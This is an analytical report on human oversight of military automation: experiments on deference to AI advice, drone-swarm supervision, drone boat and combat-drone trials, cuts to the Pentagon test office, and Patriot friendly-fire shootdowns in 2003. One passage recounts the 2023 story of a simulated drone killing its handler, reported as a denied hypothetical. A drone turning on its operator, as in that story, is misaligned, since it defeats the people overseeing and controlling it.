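Switching was not necessarily an error, because the advice was right half the time. Participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice images, hardly better than guessing between two answers, so following the advice would not have made them less accurate. By contrast, Holbrook's participants could do their task fairly well unaided, which is why deferring to the advice reduced their accuracy so much.

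### West Point cadets

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same aircraft test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. The researchers thought cadets might rely on machines more because they expect to fight at high speed, or less because their training makes them more careful.

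| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

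The adjusted figures take account of age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The difference is unlikely to be chance, although the cadets' rate rests on only 20 errors. (The paper's text and tables disagree about how often people changed their answers overall. The text gives 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, and the tables 14% and 23%. Either way, cadets changed theirs a little over half as often.)

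The cause of the difference is much less certain. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, for a little course credit, and they were far better at recognising the aircraft. A higher practice score did not predict fewer errors once the analysis allowed for the other factors, which counts against skill as the whole explanation. Background in AI didn't predict errors either, but this is only weak evidence against the earlier theory, because the analysis tested for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped, but say they cannot prove it. Finding out would require training some cadets and not others, then testing both groups.

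The participants were also cadets, who are not yet officers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a tired captain would act while protecting a battery and answering to a colonel over the phone. It is still better evidence about future officers than a survey of the public could be.

### Rejecting good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups ignored good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Both figures are questionable. The cadets' total of 516 trials is what one would expect if the researchers had included every easier trial with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet. The advice would have been right in about 258 of these trials, and the researchers counted 229 of them as rejections. But the cadets had identified 77% of the practice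 aircraft correctly, so they would usually have had the right answer before seeing the advice. Most of the "rejections" were therefore probably cadets keeping a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed. The published counts do not show how often cadets rejected correct advice that contradicted their own answer.

(The same problem does not affect the main result, since a person can follow wrong advice only by changing an answer.)

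Evidence of distrust is better where the advice concerns right and wrong. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants in both groups weighed the number of deaths against moral principles, but those with the robot often doubted that a machine could understand the question. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some would use it for intelligence but not for advice. None mentioned following it blindly, and those who followed its recommendation gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

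However, people's explanations are a poor guide to how much the advice influenced them, because someone who changes an answer after hearing a robot's advice can nearly always find a reason afterwards. Holbrook's participants might have given good reasons too, yet they changed most of their answers when a random process disagreed. It would also be reasonable to trust software to recognise a wing shape but not to weigh lives. A crew that did so could accept the computer's identification too easily while sincerely insisting that they make the moral decision themselves.

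Attitudes towards AI do not consistently predict who will defer to it. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment with real and synthetic faces, in which people who viewed AI positively seemed more likely to be misled by its guidance. In the West Point analysis, attitudes to AI did not predict errors. Professional experience is not a consistent predictor either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's reading of a mammogram. It also cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems that automation had failed to report.

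The advice in the robot and aircraft-identification experiments was scripted rather than produced by a working AI model. Scripting lets researchers make the advice wrong at random and so establish its causal effect. But a real recognition system is more likely to fail on blurred or half-hidden objects that the operator also finds difficult. The operator's confidence, which gave Holbrook's participants some protection against bad advice, would then be lowest when the system was wrong.

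### One commander and a hundred robots

In these experiments people judged one target at a time, whereas in the Pentagon's OFFSET trials a single person directed a whole fleet. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the 183-vehicle team's commanders during the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

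The commander sat in a separate room wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the training town, laid out like a sand table. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Every five seconds, software used the readings to estimate overall workload from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% reached that level, which is roughly half an hour out of 17 hours. The commanders also rated themselves about every ten minutes, and their average ratings for overall workload over the first four days were between 22 and 37 out of 100.

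The estimates have a serious gap, so the 3.2% could easily be too low. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, probably the largest part of the job for someone looking around a virtual town. They substituted a constant average from a model of a different task, supervising a simulated remotely piloted aircraft, which cannot capture the moments when there was too much to look at. The noise meter also kept failing, and some shifts had no speech data, so the researchers filled in those values too.

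The two commanders had both helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The count of "100 robots" includes simulated vehicles. On the main days of data collection there were between 81 and 93 physical vehicles, and the total passed 100 because the team added between 30 and 125 simulated ones. The commander gave orders to both kinds in the same way. The two commanders worked together on the largest swarm, which had 140 physical and 60 simulated vehicles.

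Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in phases. The commander loaded it, started each phase when conditions seemed right, and added orders as information came in. A typical order was to survey a building. Software could then choose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who can "select a play to be executed" and make small adjustments. The commander could also stop or recall a vehicle, or choose individual vehicles for a job, although choosing them took longer.

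Printed coded markers stood in for hostile forces, non-combatants, explosives and other objects, so the commander did not have to tell fighters from civilians. A vehicle read the marker, looked up its meaning in a table and responded automatically, for instance by using a short-range radio signal to "neutralise" an enemy. People decided where to search and when to move to the next phase, while software handled detection, identification (which the markers made artificially easy) and much of the response. The exercise is good evidence that one trained person can direct a search by a hundred vehicles, but it had no comparison group and was not designed to measure wrong decisions about force.

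Headlines about one person controlling a hundred robots leave out the people who helped. The single commander's teammates watched for safety hazards, ran the software that assigned vehicles, and changed batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes in the air. The other OFFSET team divided its people into five roles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that this team's "commander" followed events on the screen but did not direct the swarm. An operator turned the plan into orders, and a "health engineer" monitored the network and the vehicles and could help with individual machines.

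A supervisor who looks at individual reports can catch machine errors. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in another DARPA competition, where robots explored underground and only one person could direct them. The team had planned for very little human involvement, but at the first event the supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong objects or locations. As the fleet grew, the supervisor's workload increased substantially until the team improved the interface. Checking each report was useful, but supervisors have to give up this sort of work as the number of vehicles rises.

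### Why attention fades

In Holbrook's and Horowitz and Kahn's experiments, participants had to give an answer in every trial, and half the cadets finished the survey within 12 minutes. But the operator of a battery in automatic mode may watch for hours without having to make a decision. Researchers distinguish between errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues measured only errors of commission. Someone supervising an automatic weapon could easily make an error of omission by failing to notice that the weapon is about to fire at the wrong target.

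In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the clock test, prompted by the difficulties of airborne radar operators. It became the classic demonstration that people get worse at keeping watch over time. People watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists still disagree about why. One explanation is that continuous watching is hard mental work and uses up people's capacity for it. Another is that the task is so dull that their thoughts wander. Rest breaks should help under either explanation, but giving the operator more to do should help only if boredom is the problem.

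Rare mistakes are harder for a supervisor to catch, for reasons that have little to do with tiredness. Suppose a machine makes one mistake in 1,000 identifications and a proper check takes 20 seconds. The operator then needs about five and a half hours of checking to find each mistake. Nearly all of that effort will seem wasted, so a sensible person learns to check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a machine can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the remaining mistakes, although the combined system may still make fewer errors overall.

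Failures to notice were also the main cause of delay in Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, even though its operators had a steady supply of tasks. The OFFSET commanders, who were busy, also got tired. Their average fatigue rating was about 52 out of 100 on both a three-hour shift and a three-and-a-half-hour shift, compared with 18 in a one-hour session earlier in the exercise. The ratings come from two people and different missions, so they cannot establish how fast fatigue builds up, and they do not measure whether the commanders were missing more. To measure that in a weapon crew, researchers would need to put rare, realistic errors into a full watch, at hours when soldiers stand watch, and count how many the crew caught.

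### Displays, explanations and delays

If people rely on advice too much because they cannot tell how good it is, the obvious remedy is to tell them. The aircraft experiment used a very simple form of confidence display, describing the adviser as either well tested or still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser, while comparable young members of the public barely distinguished between the two descriptions. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the label carried no information about whether the advice was correct, although Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. The result establishes that a label can influence trained people. An accurate label should help them, but a label based on trials that no longer match the battlefield will most mislead the people who pay most attention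 to labels.

A general warning that a machine can be wrong is probably not enough to stop people from relying on it too much. Holbrook's robot told all participants that it was fallible, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed with them. The warning may have reduced this deference, but there was no unwarned group for comparison.

Explaining an AI system's output to its users has had mixed results. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. A line on the screen reading "speed and altitude match a missile" might persuade an operator without giving them anything to check. A display that also showed which identification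 checks had failed or had never been made would at least help the operator see what to investigate.

The third remedy is to make people think before they can accept the advice, using measures called cognitive forcing functions. For example, the system can require a period of thought before it shows the advice, or show the advice only when the user asks. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. Holbrook's team suggests trying them on life-or-death decisions but did not test this.

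Their own results give some reason for caution. Participants committed to an answer, with as much time as they wanted, before the robot spoke, which is close to the first of these measures. They still changed their answers in 58% and 67% of disagreements. They might have done so even more often if the robot had spoken first, which a future experiment could test by changing the order. In a missile battery, the picture and the recommendation come from the same computer, so an operator who has to think first may have no independent information on which to base a judgement.

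A remedy for overreliance on a machine can make operators reject too many correct answers. If a machine is right 95% of the time and an operator 75% of the time, with two possible answers and independent mistakes, they will disagree in 27.5% of cases, and the machine will be right in about six out of seven of those. An interface that only made the operator more likely to overrule the machine would reject about six correct answers for every error it caught. This ratio is very different when most alarms are false, as in the earlier example with 4,000 friendly tracks for each hostile one. Researchers therefore have to test an interface at a realistic ratio of friendly to hostile targets, and count both the machine's errors that operators accept and the correct answers they reject. An experiment in which half the aircraft are enemies will tend to understate the risk of trusting the machine.

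Forced delays also use up time. In the earlier timing examples, a ten-second pause would still leave time to decide about the slow drone but would take up the whole decision window for the ballistic missile.

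## What trials of unmanned systems have shown

Experiments with scripted advice measure how people respond to a machine, but not how often a real one goes wrong. Armed forces try to find that out in trials, which usually start with simulation, move to real vehicles on a closed range, and end with an ordinary crew using the system on a realistic mission.

### From simulation to an ordinary crew

In a simulation, the autonomy software steers a model of a vehicle through a model of the world. Testers can run thousands of cases overnight, including some too dangerous to try with a real aircraft. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they connect the vehicle's actual computer to a simulation that feeds it artificial sensor readings. Both methods reveal only faults that occur under conditions the model can reproduce. If the model delivers every radio message perfectly, the tests will not show what the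 vehicle does when a message is lost.

Testers have to check simulations against physical tests. The Pentagon's independent testing office, headed by the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reviews whether they do. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the office rejected one test plan and one broader test strategy in fiscal year 2025 because there were too few resources to validate the simulations. It also notes that recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated.

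In 2023 a US Air Force colonel reportedly described a simulation in which a drone killed its handler, and the story spread widely online. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) quotes an Air Force spokesperson who said that the service had run no such simulation and that this was a "hypothetical thought experiment". A thought experiment can suggest a failure worth testing for, but it is not evidence that a drone has behaved that way.

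Trials on a range use real vehicles in wind and waves, but part of the battle is often simulated. A drone may fire a missile at a "digital target", which exists only as data. This tests the release of the weapon and the connections between aircraft, missile and operator, but not whether the drone's sensors could find a real aircraft or tell whether it was friendly.

In an operational test, the people who will use the system take it on a realistic mission. DOT&E judges effectiveness, meaning whether a unit equipped with the system can do its job, and suitability, meaning whether the system is reliable, safe and usable enough. The office says surveys are often the only way to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys can identify operators who feel overloaded, but they miss machine mistakes that operators never noticed. To catch those mistakes, testers need to compare what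 the crew did with a record of what was actually present.

In jamming tests, testers transmit against the control link, satellite navigation or radar and watch how the system responds. They also need to record the signals on the air, because otherwise they may not be able to tell afterwards whether the jamming or an ordinary fault caused a failure. DOT&E wants mobile receivers to make these recordings, and more transmitters that can imitate an advanced enemy's jamming of navigation and data links.

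### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

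p ≈ 3/n

| Trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

(The table uses exact values. The short formula is slightly too high for small n, and gives 30% for ten clean trials.)

After 300 trials without a failure, a failure rate of 1% is still possible. That is far too high for a weapon that has to identify thousands of friendly aircraft. The Patriot incidents that the Defense Science Board described occurred roughly once in every 20,000 coalition sorties. To show by trials alone that a new battery has a lower rate, testers would need 60,000 trials without a failure, which would take more than 16 years at ten a day.

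An average score can also hide a failure that happens every time in one rare situation. For example, identification software might be right 99% of the time when a friendly aircraft's transponder works and always wrong when it doesn't. If transponders fail in 1% of trials, the software scores about 98%. If jamming then silences a fifth of them, the score drops to 79%, even though the software hasn't changed. Testers would do better to report the two situations separately and to run far more trials with silent transponders than normal traffic would include.

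The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. Running a deterministic simulation 300 times with the same inputs gives the same result each time. Thirty boats with the same software may all stop for the same reason, which is closer to one failure than to thirty. Whenever engineers change the software, the earlier trials become weaker evidence because they tested a slightly different system.

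### Drone boats in 2025

The US Navy had trouble in trials of drone boats in three successive months of 2025. Some of the trials were part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of air and sea drones quickly. The causes fall into three kinds, although one accident can involve more than one: software faults, wrong commands from operators, and integration faults, in which components that work separately fail when connected.

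In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Personnel worked overnight to tow them in, finishing at nine the next morning. This account comes from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as relayed by *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a Law in Action blog post hostile to Anduril. The newspaper had seen a Navy follow-up report in which personnel complained that company representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The account doesn't make clear why the boats rejected the inputs, so the fault could lie in Lattice, in its connection to the boats, or in what operators sent. Idling is a sensible default when a boat rejects its inputs, but the drifting boats became a possible hazard to other vessels in the exercise.

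The June accident is much better documented. Katrina Manson describes it in a passage from her book *Project Maven*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Support vessels were towing drone boats out of a Californian harbour with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. One drone, running software from the defence contractor L3Harris, suddenly switched into autonomy mode, which required it to stay 80 metres from every other object. It was still tied to the towboat, so it could not get clear. It sped up and slowed down, swung from side to side, and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. Then it turned and advanced towards him. Another captain put his vessel between them while a third boat pulled the man out.

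A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. The operator made an error, but the design also allowed one stray message to start a boat that was under tow. The fixes were a physical button on the boats to block accidental commands and a prominent display of the current mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. Manson says it remains unclear why the drone turned back towards the captain, which neither the stray message nor the 80-metre rule explains.

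The accident also bears on human control. Someone on the dock could unlock the drone remotely, but the towboat captain, whose boat was roped to it and who was in the most danger, had no way to take it over.

In July, during a test off California, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, leapt over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos, reported that Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reports that the moving boat approached at high speed and rode up after it hit a wave. The public reporting gives no separate cause for the stall or for the second boat's failure to avoid a stationary object.

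The best available explanation of the June and July accidents comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who told Reuters that both involved a combination of software failures and human error. The person mentioned communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers, which is an integration fault. This account fits a programme that put different companies' software on the same boats. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

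Two other people told Reuters that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had since paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The pause is not proof that L3Harris's software caused the collision, and the Pentagon would not discuss the reasons for it. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". That defence has some merit, because engineers run trials partly to find faults before anyone relies on the system, and a developer who reports no failures may be running easy tests.

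The boats' failure rate is not public. Calculating it would require the number of runs as well as the number of accidents. Manson reports that Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel, or sending one on a mission where it had to coordinate with other vehicles.

### Drone wingmen

The US Air Force is testing two jet drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, that will fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A began flight tests that October. According to Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025), the makers test the aircraft first, Edwards Air Force Base evaluates them independently, and an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base assesses how they would work in service.

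The YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A each combine flight controls with separate mission software that turns orders into manoeuvres. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a flight of more than four hours in which a person on the ground sent a YFQ-42A mission-level commands and software from Collins Aerospace carried them out. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports that a YFQ-44A switched from one company's mission software to another's during a single flight. Being able to change suppliers is convenient for the buyer but adds combinations to test, since a clean record with one package is little evidence of how the next will perform.

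On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An aircraft's balance affects how strongly its nose responds to the controls, so an autopilot using the wrong figures can make the wrong corrections. The company changed the software, reviewed the accident with the Air Force, and announced in May that flights had resumed.

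On that account, a software fault caused the crash, and the fault affected basic flying rather than tactics or targets. General Atomics did not say whether the program had miscalculated from correct data or whether someone had given it bad data, which would make the accident partly an operator error. An independent investigation could settle this, but the public explanation comes from the manufacturer.

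Both aircraft have since fired a missile. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a YFQ-44A launched an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target in July 2026. The Air Force said that a human operator makes every decision to release a weapon. In November, the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay, also at a digital target, according to *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (Indian Defense News, 2026). These first shots in a planned series showed that each aircraft can launch a missile. They are almost no evidence of reliability, because one successful trial is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 95%.

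Two other trials come closer to testing how people would direct the aircraft. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) describes an exercise in which airmen serviced, refuelled, loaded and relaunched YFQ-44As over several days while the Air Force's operational testers collected data. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to one YFQ-44A in flight, and its software chose the manoeuvres. The pilot was flying the F-22 at the same time. The announcement did not include how much attention the drone needed, the figure that would matter most for estimating how many drones one pilot could direct.

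### Friendly craft, decoys and silent transponders

Friendly craft took part in several of these trials. The drone boats shared the water with other drones, and the boat in the July collision hit one of them. The DARPA swarm exercises put scores of friendly vehicles in one small town. YFQ-44As flew in the same local airspace as crewed aircraft in the July exercise, and an F-22 accompanied one in October. But sharing space with friendly craft tests separation and coordination. To test identification, a trial must include a friendly craft that the system or its operator could plausibly mistake for an enemy, and check whether either does.

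Neither Military Embedded Systems nor ExecutiveGov mentions decoys, jamming or degraded IFF in describing those two trials. Testers may have included such conditions without announcing it, since air forces have good reasons to keep them secret. But the published successes do not show that the tested aircraft would cope with a friendly aircraft whose transponder did not reply.

Shortages listed by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, suggest that realistic identification tests are hard to arrange anywhere. DOT&E reports that the US Army no longer has its own fighter aircraft to play the enemy in tests of how air defences track and identify targets, and has to borrow them from the other services. The Navy needs approved stand-ins for swarms of air and sea drones in tests of shipboard lasers. The office says the Pentagon also still needs a joint simulation of integrated air defence that covers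 the sensors, weapons and command networks of all the services. Until it has one, testers will find it difficult to reproduce a case in which a gap between networks causes one service's battery to misjudge another service's aircraft.

### The test office and its smaller staff

DOT&E oversees many kinds of weapons, so its totals do not show how autonomous systems in particular performed. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it judged testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4, about the same proportions as over the previous nine years. The systems themselves did worse than usual on effectiveness and suitability but better on survivability, the ability to withstand attack, including cyberattack. Of the systems it could judge on each measure, 4 of 11 were effective (36%, against 53% over the previous nine years), 3 of 13 were suitable (23%,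 against 48%) and 6 of 12 were survivable (50%, against 30%).

These samples are small. If the underlying rates had stayed the same, chance alone would produce an effectiveness result this poor in about one year in five, and a suitability result this poor in about one in seventeen. The suitability result is therefore some evidence of a real decline. The problems the office commonly finds are more informative than the totals. They include immature software, poor network connections and too little training, all of which would matter for a drone that relies on a radio link and a supervisor. In 10 of its 28 evaluation reports, the office lacked the data for a full assessment.

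The office had lost most of its staff by then. In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered cuts to functions he called redundant and estimated that they would save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office was cut from 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Hegseth argued that the office slowed the delivery of weapons. Former senior defence officials replied that the cuts risked removing a critical independent check, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

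The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Its staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Ending a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Breaking Defense also reported gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, which tests under jamming depend on.

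The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173, according to a protest letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that cites the audit. Some of the removed programmes had ended or merged, so not every removal reduced scrutiny. Fast-track programmes are more worrying, because as of February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 under one rapid-acquisition route, as Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports. The office's staff feared that the services would use such routes to avoid operational testing.

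Much of this evidence about risk comes from warnings by the remaining staff, who have a stake in the matter but are also best placed to know. There is no count of the defects they missed, and one would be hard to make. The steady share of adequate tests in fiscal year 2025 offers little reassurance, because only the last four months of that year came after the order.

Outsiders will now find it harder to check test results. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon restricted access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. Members of Congress objected that the law requires a public version, but at the end of August Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing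 reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) found that readers still needed a Defense Department access card. The other main public source on major American weapons programmes is GAO's yearly assessment. Earlier in 2026, defence officials also blocked GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter from release, for the first time in more than 20 years.

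## Investigations of air and missile defence errors against crewed aircraft

Realistic identification trials are hard to arrange, so much of the evidence about attacks on friendly aircraft comes from combat. When an air defence unit shoots down an aircraft from its own side, investigators can question the crew, examine recordings and trace the orders. They can often work out how one failure led to the next. They are less able to say how often such failures happen, because boards of inquiry do not examine the cases in which a battery tracked a friendly aircraft and did not fire.

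In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In both cases the system had reported a missile. According to the Defense Science Board, the Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

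### The Tornado

The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, as Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, recounts. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He later led the Army's study of human performance in the two shootings. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

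Patriot units worked under Air Force control, but their rules allowed them to engage an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. Classifying the aircraft as one therefore permitted the battery to fire. The classification also gave the crew reason to think they were in danger, since such a missile would be heading for their radar.

A correct reply from the Tornado's transponder should have shown that the computer was wrong, but IFF was unreliable throughout the war. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly. In its public summary, the Board describes the unreliability as a weakness of the whole campaign and does not trace the Tornado's case to a particular piece of equipment.

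The data links between the defences were weak, so a crew also could not rely on another unit to correct its air picture. Controllers elsewhere might therefore know that an aircraft was friendly when the crew of a battery on its route did not.

Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode, in which an operator can still halt an engagement or abort the interceptor in flight. To save the Tornado, someone would have had to doubt a classification that the crew had been trained to trust, while it indicated an attack on their own position.

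The Board counts a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. Accounts of the war's automation failures can easily omit this incident because the pilot misidentified the battery rather than the reverse. It shows that poor identification and missing data links also affected people outside the batteries.

### A false missile and a real F/A-18

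*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a safeguard that commanders added after the Tornado was lost. Batteries put their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system engaged it.

Later the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. There was no missile, and the track was afterwards attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who was supervising the engagement from the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare to fire. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the software had classified the track as one, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries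 were in or forgot in the rush.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker for the final approach. While searching for the ballistic missile, the seeker detected the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

Hawley's 2007 report and the Defense Science Board both say that the system classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which suggests that the computer tracked the aircraft and misclassified it. In the fuller account, the computer generated a false missile track from interference, and the interceptor then homed in on the aircraft. If that is right, even a perfect transponder on the F/A-18 might not have saved it, because the crew were assessing the false track, which could not send a reply. A check with another radar would have been more useful, since interference at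 one site may not appear at another.

The safeguard also changed the effect of the familiar order to get ready. With launchers on standby and the software in automatic mode, following that order would cause the system to fire. A dock operator made a similar mistake in 2025 by accidentally unlocking a drone boat's autonomy mode. In both cases a person had control over the weapon or vehicle but did not know what their action would make it do.

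An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that he had enough evidence after the launch to end the engagement. Hawley thought this was unfair and a clear example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. In his view, the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The two positions are partly compatible. The evidence may well have been there, but the director would have had to find, interpret and act on it while the interceptor was in flight, and he did not think he had given an order to shoot.

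The Air Force then barred the Patriots from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed them from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. The Patriots fired no more interceptors in that campaign and so hit no more friendly aircraft. No more ballistic missiles came either, so the campaign did not show how much the rule would have weakened missile defence.

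### How crews came to trust the automatic mode

An engineer at one of Patriot's main contractors told Hawley that the company had adapted the firing logic for the system's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would have been a relatively minor concern. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more crowded and objects are harder to classify.

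Hawley took part in studies of Patriot before it entered service in 1984. The studies suggested that its automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, so the Army first instructed units not to use it. That changed after engineers gave Patriot a limited ability to stop short-range ballistic missiles, which fly too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds.

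There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but no shootings. Hawley says the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning about the known problems of people supervising automation and urging caution in using the automatic mode. The Army did not take his advice, and instead reduced operator training and put less experienced people in the crews.

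The later assessment found that the Army had also had warnings from its own tests. Hawley reports that the software sometimes misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, but information about the problem did not reach operator training or procedures. Units continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The culture, in words Hawley quotes, emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

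Training reinforced this. Crews practised routines until they could perform them smoothly, and their evaluations tested the same routines, so they could score well without ever having to question a track. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" and said that so lethal a system should not be in the hands of crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army had taught Patriot crews to defer to the system, unlike participants in the laboratory experiments, who deferred to machines they had only just encountered.

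Hawley calls the underlying problem "undisciplined automation". Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. According to Hawley, they paid little attention to what the remaining tasks were, whether a person could reasonably do them, or how to train someone for them. He therefore puts much of the responsibility on decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders made years before the war.

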